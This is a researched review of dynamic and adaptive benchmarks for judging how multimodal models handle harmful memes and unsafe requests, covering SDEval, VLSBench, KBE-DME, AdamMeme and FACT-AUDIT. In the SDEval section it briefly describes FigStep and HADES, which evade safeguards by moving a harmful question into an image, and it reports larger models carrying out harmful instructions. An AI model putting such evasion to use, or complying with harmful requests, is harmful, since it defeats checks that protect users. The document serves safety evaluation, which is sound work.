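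Unreliable labels make this problem worse. Suppose that a tenth of all cases have random labels and a model is wrong on 1 per cent of the rest. It will get about half of the random ones wrong, since nobody can predict them, and they will make up about 85 per cent of its mistakes. A benchmark that collects mistakes would then consist largely of cases with no right answer. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Hate speech benchmarks are vulnerable because people disagree about subtle cases, although expert review should remove plain labelling errors.

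In their hierarchical design, researchers run three rounds and combine the three models by vote. Annotators then look for mistakes in the combined model, and these go into the data for a second set of three rounds. A third set starts with the mistakes of both combined models, and the three combined models vote at the end. The order of the guaranteed error falls from ε² to ε³, but the process takes nine sequential rounds and can stall at an error of ε³/2. The constants in the proofs also limit the gain, because the bound of 543ε³ is lower than 11ε² only if ε is below about 2 per cent.

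All of this concerns models that researchers retrain on the collected data. *AdamMeme* rewrites memes automatically but does not change the target model, so it has no sequence of models that could keep sharing a mistake. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a test to stop finding errors after three rounds.

### Is the resulting test fair?

A test made from one model's mistakes can be a poor way to compare that model with others. If two models each get 100 out of 1,000 items wrong, with 20 mistakes in common, they are equally accurate. But on a test made from the first model's mistakes, the first model would score zero and the second 80 per cent. The scores would be reversed on a test made from the second model's mistakes.

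In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, and that it rewards developers for building models that are different without being better. They also object that if the model already handles some part of the task well, few items from that part will enter the test, and a later model that has lost the skill will not be penalised. For instance, a test of hateful memes might leave out blunt slogans because the first target model recognised them all.

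In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with 18 models and four language datasets. They filtered existing items rather than asking people to write new ones. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the texts, removed the items that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated this until few more dropped out. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining items.

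Stronger filtering models generally produced tests that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering, but none scored above 45 per cent after filtering with one of the strongest models. The models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and a model did especially badly when it shared its pretrained base with the filter. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of items on which annotators disagreed.

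Some of the instability in the rankings may be noise. When all the models score between 35 and 45 per cent on a task with three possible answers, a few lucky guesses can change their order. The extra penalty for the filtering model is harder to attribute to noise. Phang and colleagues also found signs of it in two datasets that people had written to fool a model, though they consider two datasets too few for a firm conclusion.

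Vidgen and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Their first model scored a macro-F1 of 44.84 per cent on the round 1 test set, which annotators had written to defeat it, but 66.07 on the round 3 set. Versions trained only on data from rounds 2, 3 or 4 scored between 72 and 81 on the round 1 set. The round 1 set was clearly much harder for the model that annotators had targeted, but the gap does not measure unfairness alone, because the later versions had the advantage of training on adversarial entries.

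### What defenders of the method reply

In the Dynabench paper, published before Phang and colleagues' experiments, Kiela and colleagues anticipate much of the criticism. They argue that the worst case matters more than the average one when a model will deal with people in a critical setting. This argument applies strongly to moderation, where people who post hateful content also look for wording that gets through. It justifies searching for a model's mistakes, but not using them to rank another model.

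To address that problem, they propose putting several models with different architectures in the loop, so that the items depend less on the quirks of any one model. They also recommend testing on every round, not only the latest, along with good static test sets and preferably natural data. This would restore the easy cases that Bowman and Dahl expect to disappear. They admit that they cannot account for models that do not exist yet, and they assume that current models are good enough for their combined mistakes to be a reasonable guide.

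Wallace and colleagues found that hypotheses written against the updated model had a more varied vocabulary and were less alike than those written without a model. They also contained fewer accidental clues to the label. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis, without the paragraph, scored 69.7 per cent on them, compared with 75.4 per cent on those written without a model. This is some evidence against the worry about coverage, that annotators would keep repeating one narrow trick. The fairness objection remains, because variety in training data does not make a test equally hard for two models.

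Bowman and Dahl themselves see a place for adversarial competitions, in which researchers compare how hard it is to find valid items that defeat each of several systems. Because the search is done separately for each model, no model is tested on items chosen because another model failed them. This seems the fairest use of the method if the searchers are equally skilled and try equally hard against each model. The models are still tested on different items, so comparing their error rates also requires an estimate of how hard those items were. Later benchmarks such as GETA are meant to provide this with a common scale of difficulty.

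## Changing items by rule: SDEval

When people search for each model's mistakes separately, the models face different items. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving every model the same altered items. It uses software to change the pictures and questions in an existing safety benchmark, following a list of changes fixed in advance, to reduce contamination and make old benchmarks harder. The items are requests to a model rather than memes, and the score depends on whether the response is safe.

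SDEval builds on a method for ordinary questions about pictures, described by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*. They compared three benchmarks with three public training sets. In the worst case, 84 per cent of a benchmark's pictures had a near-copy in the training data. For up to 33 per cent, the near-copy's caption also revealed the answer to the benchmark's question. The researchers altered the pictures and questions, and used a judge module to check that the original answer was still right. Safety questions usually have no single right answer, so SDEval has to check more loosely whether the meaning is the same.

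### One item from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark pairs the photograph of empty shelves with the question "Which foreign tourists probably stole the goods?" A safe response would point out that the photograph does not show a theft, and would not guess a nationality.

SDEval has six ways to change the text. A language model can replace up to five words with near-synonyms, giving "Which overseas visitors likely took the merchandise?" It can also rephrase the whole question, add a description, introduce spelling mistakes or mix several languages. The sixth change only adds an instruction to answer step by step.

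The simplest changes to the picture widen its borders, flip it, invert its colours or add noise. For a more thorough change, GPT-4o describes the shelves in detail and an image generator draws a new picture from the description. Editing software can also insert an object such as a shopping trolley, add text, or redraw the scene as a watercolour, sketch or comic.

Four further changes move content between text and picture. One generates a new picture from the original picture and a reworded question. Another puts a description of an altered picture before the question, so the text now mentions a shop with bare shelves. The other two, FigStep and HADES, come from research on how models' safeguards fail. FigStep presents the question as writing in an image, and HADES moves the question's key words into the picture.

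A validator then checks whether the altered item still has the same meaning. For a new picture, GPT-4o compares it with the original and triggers another attempt if something essential is missing. A drawing of full shelves should fail this check. The target model answers the items that pass, and a scorer judges whether each response is safe. Naming a nationality would count as unsafe, and explaining that nobody can identify a thief from the photograph would count as safe.

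The body of the paper reports no human check of the validator. This is a serious gap because small changes of wording can alter what a safe answer is. "Took the merchandise" no longer implies a theft, so "probably the last tour group" becomes a fairly innocent reply. Similarly, in the paper's own example, a question about which religious group was most likely responsible for a terrorist attack becomes one about a "violent incident", which need not be terrorism. GPT-4o does much of the rewriting as well as the checking, so a misreading that causes a bad rewrite may also lead it to approve that rewrite.

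### How far the scores moved

Wang, Tian and colleagues altered two benchmarks. MLLMGuard has questions in English and Chinese on privacy, bias, toxicity, truthfulness and legality. VLSBench has 2,241 pairs of pictures and questions, 12 per cent of which concern hate. The researchers tested 17 models, four of them proprietary.

SDEval reports two measures on MLLMGuard. The perfect answer rate is the share of responses that are safe and responsible. The attack success degree measures how harmful the responses are, so lower is better. To compare the changes, SDEval applies each one separately and reports the results for InternVL-Chat-V1.5, an open model.

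| Kind | Change | Perfect answer rate (%) | Attack success degree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original items | 40.2 | 32.4 |
| Text | Word replacement | 26.9 | 38.7 |
| Text | Paraphrase | 26.1 | 36.7 |
| Text | Added description | 30.7 | 33.0 |
| Text | Spelling mistakes | 30.7 | 35.6 |
| Text | Mixed languages | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Text | Step-by-step instruction | 31.0 | 32.7 |
| Picture | Borders, flips, colours, noise | 36.5 | 34.0 |
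| Picture | Added writing | 29.6 | 33.7 |
| Picture | Added object | 26.5 | 39.4 |
| Picture | New picture from a description | 26.1 | 34.9 |
| Picture | New style | 26.4 | 35.2 |
| Both | Reworded question used for a new picture | 24.4 | 35.1 |
| Both | Picture described in the text | 31.7 | 34.9 |
| Both | FigStep | 17.1 | 42.0 |
| Both | HADES | 28.5 | 35.7 |

The perfect answer rate fell by an average of 10.5 points for the text changes, 11.2 for the picture changes and 14.8 for those that combine the two. Without FigStep, the average for the combined changes is 12.0.

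The two measures do not always agree. Asking the model to answer step by step, which does not change the question's meaning, barely affected the harmfulness of the responses but lowered the perfect answer rate by nine points. The perfect answer rate evidently depends on the form of an answer as well as its safety, so a fall does not necessarily mean that the model became more dangerous.

For the main tests, the researchers used word replacement and FigStep, which they considered the most influential changes. The perfect answer rate on MLLMGuard fell for all 17 models, by eight points on average. The falls ranged from under three points for Yi-VL-34B to about 18 for InternVL-3-78B. Every model's safety rate, the share of responses that refuse or give a suitable warning, also fell on VLSBench.

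| Model | MLLMGuard, perfect answer rate: original (%) | Altered (%) | VLSBench, safety rate: original (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.4 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.7 | 42.5 | 38.2 | 29.9 |
| o3 | 43.4 | 30.2 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o | 40.4 | 24.7 | 58.5 | 52.8 |

Some of these numbers should be treated with caution. GPT-4o's refusals and warnings on the original VLSBench items add up to 63.2 per cent, not 58.5, and two open models have exactly the same refusal, warning and safety rates on those items. It is also unclear why InternVL-Chat-V1.5's perfect answer rate on MLLMGuard was 29.3 per cent in the main test, higher than under either word replacement or FigStep alone. The results have no margins of error, so differences of a few points between models may not mean much.

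Wang, Tian and colleagues interpret the falls in scores as a sign that models had memorised safe answers, and conclude that their changes reduce the effect of leakage. The evidence does not establish this, because the researchers chose the changes that lowered scores, and FigStep would probably lower scores even on unpublished items. A better test would apply the same changes to published and unpublished items of similar difficulty. If scores fell further on the published ones, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

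Part of the fall may also come from models misreading the altered questions. The researchers applied the same changes to MMVet and MMBench, which test general ability, and every model's accuracy fell by one to seven points. They conclude that most models are less robust in safety than in ability. But the rate of perfect answers and accuracy are different scales, so losing eight points on the first is not clearly worse than losing three on the second.

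### Why SDEval is not adaptive

Let an original item be *P* = (*T*, *I*), where *T* is the text and *I* the picture. SDEval applies the chosen changes, *D*, to produce a new item *P*′ = *D*(*P*). SDEval is a dynamic benchmark but not an adaptive one, because the target model's answers go only to the scorer, and neither the answers nor the scorer's output is used to alter the items.

Models influenced the test in one indirect way, because the researchers chose word replacement and FigStep after trying the changes on models from the Qwen-VL, InternVL and Yi-VL families, which they then included in the main test. As with Phang and colleagues' filtering, this could have made the items especially hard for those families. There is no sign that it did, since the perfect answer rate fell by an average of 7.7 points for the ten models from these families and 8.5 points for the other seven.

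Using the same changes for every model makes the models easier to compare. GPT-4o dropped from sixth place to eleventh on the altered version of MLLMGuard, and this cannot be because it received harder items than the other models. This advantage lasts only while researchers keep the same altered set. If they run the software again, it may produce different synonyms and pictures, and they would have to retest the older models.

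The disadvantage is that SDEval does not search for a particular model's weak points. Suppose one model answers the shelf question safely in every wording but fails when the picture is a comic, while another fails only when the wording is mild. A test limited to word replacement and FigStep would miss the first model's problem and might only hint at the second's. Running all 15 changes on every model would reveal more, but it would take 15 times as much testing and find only weaknesses that someone had thought to put on the list. It also would not follow up a failure with slightly different wordings, as an adaptive test can.

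### Safe responses without recognition

SDEval measures whether a model responds safely, which a model can do without recognising what is wrong. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, examined four earlier multimodal datasets and found that the question usually revealed the danger in the picture. In SafeBench, for example, an automatic safety judge classed 54.8 per cent of the question-picture pairs as harmful, and the question was harmful by itself in 54.4 per cent of all pairs. A model could therefore refuse nearly all of the harmful pairs without looking at the picture.

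Training the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B on safety examples without pictures raised its rate of safe responses on SafeBench from 51 to 96 per cent, about as high as training on pictures and text. VLSBench is meant to prevent models from relying on the text alone by pairing each picture with a question that sounds harmless on its own. On these items, models trained only on text did worse than models trained on both.

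Some of SDEval's changes could again let models recognise the danger from the text alone. One of them puts a software-generated description of the picture before the question, and that description may reveal the danger. The main test on VLSBench did not use this change, but applying the full list to that benchmark would risk undoing what makes it useful.

On VLSBench, Claude 4 Sonnet's refusals rose from 11.8 to 18.8 per cent of responses after the changes, while its warnings fell from 35.5 to 25.4 per cent. The safety rate counts both equally. But a warning that describes the danger is good evidence that the model noticed it, and a bare refusal is weaker evidence because the model may only have reacted to an unusual-looking prompt. VLSBench also leaves out safe pairs, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

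A model may also understand the danger and comply anyway. InternVL-3-78B had a higher perfect answer rate than the 9B and 14B versions on the original MLLMGuard items, but a lower one on the altered items. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at understanding what users want and therefore more likely to carry out harmful instructions. That explanation does not involve a failure to recognise harm, so it fits poorly with their other claim, that models whose scores fall "do not really understand the unsafe factors". Researchers could test the two explanations by separately asking each model what is harmful about an altered item and comparing that answer with its response to the item.

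*MME-Safety* (2026) partly separates these abilities by assessing basic performance, risk exposure and safety awareness as distinct dimensions. It also records how well each part of an item hides the harm, which would help show whether a failure is due to mild wording or a picture that is hard to interpret.

### Changing the knowledge instead of the wording

SDEval tries to change how an item is expressed while keeping its meaning. *KBE-DME* (Zhang, Zhang and Wan, 2025) makes questions about pictures harder by changing what a model has to know, but it does not test harm.

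GPT-4o breaks a question down into links, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "woodpecker, type of, bird". It identifies the links needed to reach the answer, then adds one that starts from that answer. In the paper's example, the original question is what kind of birds are in a picture, and the answer is "woodpecker". The extended questions are what taxonomic order the birds belong to (Piciformes), then what their typical habitat is (forests), and then what the main vegetation there is (trees). The picture stays the same throughout.

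The researchers applied this to two sets of questions, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, and tested five models. All five did worse with each added link. On OK-VQA, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50.3 per cent to 47.6, then 42.1, then 39.2. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, had the highest score on the original questions, 53.5 per cent, but the lowest after one added link, 36.5. Zhang and colleagues regard a sharp first drop as a possible sign of contamination, though the model may instead have lacked the extra knowledge.

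Their paper reports a human check of the new items, which the body of the SDEval paper does not. People examined 150 of the items and judged 95 per cent to be reasonable questions. Even so, an added link may not always make a question harder. Someone who has never heard of Piciformes can still guess that the birds live among trees, so the last question in the example may be easier than the second.

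KBE-DME is also dynamic but not adaptive, because the number of links it adds does not depend on the target's answers. Counting links in this way could still be useful for harmful memes, since the tour bus caption takes more steps of inference than "Freedonians steal everything". If researchers recorded these steps for each version of a caption, they could tell whether a rewrite had only made the wording milder or had also made the meme require more reasoning.

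## AdamMeme: how the test rewrites memes in response to a model's answers

AdamMeme uses a target model's scores to choose which meme to change next and gives those scores to the agent that writes the new caption, whereas SDEval applies the same list of changes for every model. The picture stays the same, but the new caption words the harmful idea more mildly to test whether the model can still explain it.

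Chen and colleagues divide the procedure into mining, scoring and refinement. Mining sorts memes by type of harm, scoring grades the explanation of each meme given by the model being tested, and refinement rewrites some of the captions and tests the model again. OpenAI's GPT-4o does everything except answer as the model being tested. It has separate instructions for each task, and the paper calls each instructed copy an agent.

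### Mining: sorting memes by type of harm

Chen and colleagues drew 5,000 memes at random from the Hateful Memes Challenge, HarM and MAMI. They used GPT-4o to judge which ones were harmful instead of relying on the memes' existing human labels.

Three agents receive each meme with a list of categories, which at first contains race, gender, religion, nationality, disability and animals. Each agent names every category that applies, or none if the meme seems harmless. A meme is assigned a category if at least two agents choose it, and memes without a category are removed.

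An agent can also propose a new category for a harm that doesn't fit the list. A second agent then checks that the meme contains this harm, and a third checks that the category is neither too narrow nor too broad and doesn't overlap with an existing one. In the paper's example, an agent proposed "Islamophobia", but the third agent rejected it because the religion category already covered it. The two proposals that passed both checks were child exploitation and political harm, which became the largest category. The definition of political harm includes divisive rhetoric about political leaders, so it too could cover satire.

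Mining produced 4,882 items. Each item is a meme paired with one category, so a meme that fits two categories counts twice. The total is surprisingly high, because people had labelled no more than about half of the memes in each source collection as harmful, which suggests at most about 2,500 harmful memes in a sample of 5,000. Those would need an average of two categories each to produce 4,882 items. The agents may have assigned several categories to many memes, or they may have flagged many that people considered harmless. Some of the extra flags could be correct, since MAMI's annotators looked only for misogyny and a meme with no misogyny could still be racist. Others could be false alarms, perhaps including Facebook's benign confounders, and these would count as harmful in the rest of the test.

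For each item, another agent writes a misbelief statement, one sentence summarising the false belief behind the harm. The agent is instructed not to mention the particular meme, so memes with different pictures can have similar statements. For "Freedonians steal everything", it might write "Misbelief portrays Freedonians as thieves." In the refinement stage, software searches these statements to find related memes, and the agent that rewrites a caption uses the statement as a guide to which idea to keep.

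Summarising a meme's harm as a false belief works best for stereotypes. It may leave out what makes other memes harmful, such as the intention expressed in a threat or the attitude expressed in a joke about cruelty to animals.

### Scoring: grading the explanation

Chen and colleagues randomly selected 200 items from each category, except for animals, where they used all 177. This left 1,577 items for scoring. Their earlier trials had suggested that a category needs at least 150 items for stable results.

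Three agents separately analyse the meme's potential harm in the item's category. A senior agent picks the best analysis as the reference answer, or writes a new one if none is good enough. The target model analyses the same meme, apparently in reply to the same question. One target model's answer printed in the paper specifically discusses the meme's impact on "racial or ethnic groups", which suggests that the question named the category.

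Such a question indicates roughly where the target model should look for harm. AdamMeme also has no memes meant to be harmless, so it tests whether a model can explain why a meme is harmful, but not whether it can label memes or leave harmless ones unflagged.

The judge model, which the paper calls the Scorer, scores the target's analysis against the reference answer, using whole numbers from 1 to 10. Its instructions prioritise correctness but also mention helpfulness, depth, creativity and detail. A score below 4 counts as a failure, and the failure rate is the share of items that fail.

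According to the paper, the Scorer must give less than 4 to an analysis that contains a factual error. The printed instructions only forbid a score *over* 4, so an analysis with an error can receive exactly 4 and not count as a failure. In one printed example, the Scorer even awards 5 after pointing out that the open model LLaVA-v1.6 (34B) misinterpreted a racist comparison as a claim about a woman's sex. A low failure rate therefore does not mean that the model understood nearly all the memes.

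Using three analyses for the reference answer should reduce random errors. It helps less with mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently, because the three agents, the senior agent and the Scorer are all copies of that model.

### Moving the caption out of the picture

Before testing, the program OCR-SAM erases the text from each picture. The target model then receives the cleaned picture, with the caption in the written prompt. Chen and colleagues use this format for both original and rewritten memes so that a change in presentation cannot explain a difference in scores. Erasing the text also prevents the old caption from appearing alongside the new one.

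As a result, AdamMeme does not test whether a model can read a meme's lettering. It also discards the text's position, which sometimes matters. In the GOAT-Bench meme where the word "respect" labels a gun, the erased version would show the gun and the prompt would contain the word, but nothing would indicate that the word labels the gun. A model could fail to explain such a meme because the test had removed that connection.

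### Refinement: choosing and rewriting a caption

Each item is a tuple (*i*, *t*, *c*, *b*, *s*), where *i* is the picture, *t* the caption, *c* the category, *b* the misbelief statement and *s* the target's score. The history *H* initially contains all the scored items. The software randomly selects ten items from each category as starting points, called seeds, and uses the same seeds for every target. The remaining items form a pool, *P*.

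The algorithm that Chen and colleagues published then runs a search from each seed:

1. The software finds the three items in *H* that belong to category *c* and have the misbelief statements most similar to *b*.
2. An agent called the Refiner receives these items with their scores and writes a new caption, *t*′, for picture *i*.
3. The agents prepare a new reference answer, the target analyses the rewritten meme, and the Scorer awards a new score, *s*′. The rewritten item joins *H*.
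4. If *s*′ is lower than *s*, the software takes the item in *P* whose misbelief statement is most similar to *b*, removes it from *P* and repeats the steps with that item. Otherwise, the search from this seed ends.

A search also ends once ten rewrites have lowered the score. The fourth step tests other memes with a similar misbelief because a lower score may reveal a weakness.

The Refiner's instructions are to make the harm less explicit while preserving "some aspects of the original context" of the misbelief. It receives the target's scores but not its analyses. The scores can show that the target does worse on hints than on slogans, but not whether a low score came from missing the stereotype, misreading the photograph or merely giving a short answer.

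The software compares misbelief statements using BM25, a standard search method that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. Chen and colleagues describe the results as semantically relevant, but BM25 does not compare meanings directly. It would give a low similarity score to "Misbelief portrays Freedonians as thieves" and "Misbelief claims that foreigners steal", even though the ideas are close. In the algorithm as printed, one of the three examples could also be the meme that the Refiner is about to rewrite, because that meme is already in *H* and its statement matches itself perfectly.

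Unlike SDEval, the algorithm does not separately check whether a new caption keeps the original meaning. The agents that prepare the new reference answer receive the picture, the caption and the category, but not the misbelief statement. If the Refiner softens the shelf meme so much that the accusation disappears, the item still goes into the history with its old category and misbelief. The agents might then correctly describe the meme as harmless in the reference answer, or the question might lead them to look for a harm that is no longer there. Chen and colleagues had people assess a sample of the rewritten captions afterwards, but this did not affect which ones entered the test.

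### The shelf meme in one search

This example uses invented captions, misbelief statements and scores. During mining, two of the three agents assign a meme captioned "Freedonians steal everything" to the nationality category, which is enough for the category to count. Another agent writes the misbelief statement "Misbelief portrays Freedonians as thieves." The target model correctly explains that the meme accuses a whole people of theft, and the Scorer gives this answer an 8.

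The software then happens to choose this meme as a seed. It retrieves three related memes on which the target scored 9, 8 and 4. The first two call Freedonians thieves, and the third only shows a shopkeeper locking a door as they approach. The Refiner follows the pattern of the third and writes "The Freedonian tour bus just left". The target's new answer describes the meme as celebrating a busy day for the shop, and the Scorer gives that answer a 3.

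Because 3 is lower than 8, the software searches the pool for another meme with a similar misbelief. It finds a photograph of empty picture frames captioned "Freedonians robbed the museum".

| Picture | Original caption | Score | New caption | New score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty shelves | "Freedonians steal everything" | 8 | "The Freedonian tour bus just left" | 3 | Find another meme |
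| Empty picture frames | "Freedonians robbed the museum" | 7 | "Our Freedonian guests loved the paintings" | 7 | End this search |

The target recognises the second accusation in its milder form, so its score does not fall and the software moves on to the next seed.

The search continues if a rewrite lowers the target's score and ends if it doesn't, however low the score already is. A fall from 8 to 7 on the shelf meme would have continued the search, although 7 is a good score, while a 2 on both versions would have ended it, although the model had failed twice. The search can therefore stop sooner on a weakness that is already obvious with blunt wording than on a small drop from a high score.

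The software cannot make one caption gradually milder, because it removes items from the pool and so never rewrites the same item twice. After "The Freedonian tour bus just left", it moves to another picture instead of trying a caption halfway between that one and the original. This gives a broader view of how the model handles a stereotype, but it locates the knowledge boundary for the shelf meme only roughly, somewhere between its two captions.

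Some drops in score may also be unrelated to the caption. The agents write their candidate analyses with some randomness, so a second reference answer for an unchanged meme could differ from the first and alter the score. Testing a sample of memes twice without rewriting them would show how often this happens.

### An unclear counter

The published pseudocode enforces the limit of ten with a counter that goes up by one whenever a score falls. It never sets the counter to zero, either at the start or when a new seed begins. The instructions for Chen and colleagues' released code do not explain the counter. They list four scripts to run in order, one each for mining, misbelief statements and reference answers, scoring, and refinement.

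The counter must restart for each seed, because the final datasets are too large for it to carry over. If it kept its value from one seed to the next, the software would stop rewriting memes in a category after ten drops in score. Ten seeds could then produce at most 19 rewritten memes, ten that lowered the score and nine that did not. The figures that Chen and colleagues give for GPT-4o as a target imply between 27 and 58 rewritten memes per category.

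The same figures show that "ten seeds" means ten per category, because GPT-4o received about 320 rewritten memes and ten seeds with a limit of ten drops each could have produced at most 100. Eight categories gave 80 searches, which averaged about four rewrites each.

This average is evidence that rewriting has an effect. A search ends as soon as a rewrite fails to lower GPT-4o's score, so at least 240 of the 320 rewrites must have lowered it, though few pushed it below 4. If the scores had changed at random, fewer than half of the rewrites would have lowered them, because rises and falls would be equally likely and some scores would stay the same. The count does not show why scores fell. The new captions may have made the harmful idea harder to recognise or conveyed it less clearly.

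### Settings and cost

The agents differ in their instructions and temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 where they wanted varied answers and to 0 where they wanted consistent ones.

| Task | Agents | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Sort memes and propose categories | 3 | 1 |
| Check that a meme contains a proposed new harm | 1 | 0 |
| Check that a new category fits the list | 1 | 0 |
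| Write misbelief statements | 1 | 0 |
| Write candidate analyses | 3 | 1 |
| Choose or write the reference answer | 1 | 0 |
| Grade the target (Scorer) | 1 | 0 |
| Rewrite captions (Refiner) | 1 | 0 |

The researchers tested 11 target models, also at temperature 0, and averaged the results over three runs. They left out Anthropic's Claude models, which refused most of the questions.

Evaluating one target model cost about $30 and took five hours. The released code has a separate script for the reference answers to the original memes, and the command that runs it does not name a target model, so these answers can presumably be reused for every model. But each rewritten meme needs a new caption, three analyses, a final reference answer and a grade.

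This is still far cheaper than employing people. Facebook's annotators needed 27 minutes per meme, so 320 new memes would take them 144 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the annotators' time included finding pictures and checking labels, which the automated procedure does not do for its rewritten memes.

### FACT-AUDIT, the earlier test of fact-checking

Some of the same researchers had already built a similar adaptive test, *FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models check written claims. The model being tested has to decide whether a claim is factual, non-factual or impossible to judge from the information available, and then justify its verdict.

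GPT-4o again fills every agent role. It starts with a list of scenarios, such as claims that require several steps of reasoning or news stories with mismatched headlines, and writes ten seed questions for each. Another agent checks the questions, using Wikipedia searches for those that include evidence. Three agents produce a reference answer, another checks it, and a judge grades the target model from 1 to 10. An agent then studies earlier questions and their scores and writes new ones, for up to 30 iterations per scenario. Testing each target model costs about $25 and takes about six hours.

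FACT-AUDIT adapts more fully than AdamMeme. After FACT-AUDIT has worked through its list of categories, an agent examines the target model's worst answers and proposes a new scenario, so the test can develop different categories for different models. AdamMeme's list of categories is complete before the target answers anything. Only its refinement stage is adaptive, and rewritten memes made up about a sixth of the final dataset for GPT-4o. AdamMeme is therefore less able to discover unexpected kinds of weakness, but the models it tests are easier to compare because they share most of their test items.

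FACT-AUDIT also grades differently. Its judge must give a score of 3 or less if either the verdict or the justification is poor, and any such score counts as a failure. The rule and the threshold are consistent, unlike AdamMeme's, though the judge can apply them harshly. In one example, GPT-4o correctly accepted the claim that bamboo can grow up to 35 inches in a day, but gave 35 inches as 91 centimetres instead of 89. Lin and colleagues present this as a correct verdict with a poor justification.

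Of the 13 target models, GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate, at 12 per cent, and Llama2-13B had the highest, at 57 per cent. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and graded the answers, so its lead may partly reflect a preference for its own way of reasoning. In a sample of 600 questions, three human fact-checkers accepted 90 per cent of the reference answers and 89 per cent of the grades. This agreement supports the grading overall but does not rule out a small bias in GPT-4o's favour.

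It is less clear that the adaptive questions were harder. The failure rate fell as iterations accumulated, so the later questions must have caused fewer failures on average than the earlier ones, even though the instructions were to write questions that would get low scores. Lin and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of a more comprehensive evaluation, but it could also mean that the agent was not very good at finding weaknesses.

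The paper's theory helps to explain what any adaptive failure rate measures. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of meeting case *x* in the real world, *q*(*x*) the probability that the test includes it, and *F*(*x*) a measure of how badly the model does on it. The average of *F* over real cases is equal to the average over the test if each test result has the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

E*ₚ*[*F*(*x*)] = E*_q*[*F*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

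This method is called importance sampling. Suppose 90 per cent of real claims are easy, and a model fails on 5 per cent of the easy claims and half of the hard ones. Its true failure rate is 9.5 per cent, but a test with equal numbers of easy and hard claims would give 27.5 per cent. Weighting the easy results by 0.9/0.5 and the hard ones by 0.1/0.5 corrects the figure to 9.5 per cent.

Nobody knows how common each kind of claim is, so Lin and colleagues leave out the weights and treat the result as an upper limit on the model's weakness. This limit is reasonable if the test concentrates on cases that are difficult for the model, but the falling failure rate casts doubt on whether it does.

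AdamMeme does not use weights either. It combines original and rewritten memes in a single failure rate, and it takes about 200 original items from each category, even though mining found eight times as many items about politics as about animals. The failure rate can show which of these test items a model handles poorly, but it does not estimate how often the model would fail on the memes people actually post.

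## AdamMeme: what it found and how far the findings can be trusted

Chen and colleagues published AdamMeme's results for 11 models in July 2025. GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate, at 2.18 per cent of its items. Qwen-VL-Chat, an early open model from Alibaba, had the highest, at 54.14 per cent. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover later models.

### The 11 models

| Target model | Average score (1–10) | Failure rate, original memes (%) | Failure rate, original and rewritten memes (%) |
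|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.38 | 0.70 | 2.18 |
| Step-1o-Vision | 7.44 | 2.89 | 4.97 |
| Step-1v | 6.81 | 7.29 | 9.70 |
| QwQ (32B) | 6.14 | 15.39 | 17.53 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (34B) | 6.05 | 14.59 | 18.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 6.21 | 18.41 | 20.59 |
| Doubao-Lite | 5.57 | 23.29 | 28.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (7B) | 5.05 | 32.80 | 37.06 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 4.92 | 35.41 | 38.63 |
| Doubao-Pro | 4.67 | 43.34 | 47.58 |
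| Qwen-VL-Chat | 4.13 | 51.11 | 54.14 |

ByteDance makes the Doubao models, StepFun makes the Step models, and Alibaba makes QwQ and the other Qwen models. The average scores cover original and rewritten memes together.

Adding the rewritten memes raised every model's failure rate, by between 1.48 points (GPT-4o) and 4.73 points (Doubao-Lite). The ranking barely changed, so the original memes alone would have been enough to rank these models. Only QwQ and the larger LLaVA model swapped places, and with about 1,900 items per model, a one-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

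Step-1o-Vision ranks first by average score, slightly ahead of GPT-4o, but GPT-4o ranks first by failure rate, failing less than half as often. A model can have a high average despite giving some very poor answers, and the failure rate counts scores of 4 and 9 as equally good.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not necessarily better at explaining harmful memes. Doubao-Pro did much worse than the lighter Doubao model, and Qwen-VL-Max did worse than the small Qwen2.5-VL. But the models in each pair differ in more than size. The two versions of LLaVA-v1.6 give the fairest comparison, and the larger one failed half as often as the smaller.

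### Differences between kinds of harm

The next table gives failure rates by category for five of the models, again with original and rewritten memes combined.

| Failure rate (%) | GPT-4o | Step-1v | QwQ | Doubao-Lite | Doubao-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 40.5 | 39.1 |
| Gender | 2.1 | 9.8 | 18.6 | 24.5 | 54.9 |
| Religion | 1.2 | 4.8 | 18.4 | 25.3 | 33.1 |
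| Race | 3.5 | 5.8 | 17.1 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| Animals | 3.6 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 62.0 |
| Disability | 2.5 | 17.9 | 10.3 | 16.6 | 58.8 |
| Child exploitation | 3.4 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 31.0 | 43.9 |
| Politics | 0.4 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 30.8 | 52.2 |

Disability was the hardest category for Step-1v but the easiest for QwQ and Doubao-Lite. An overall score would not show this difference, which a developer could use to decide what to work on.

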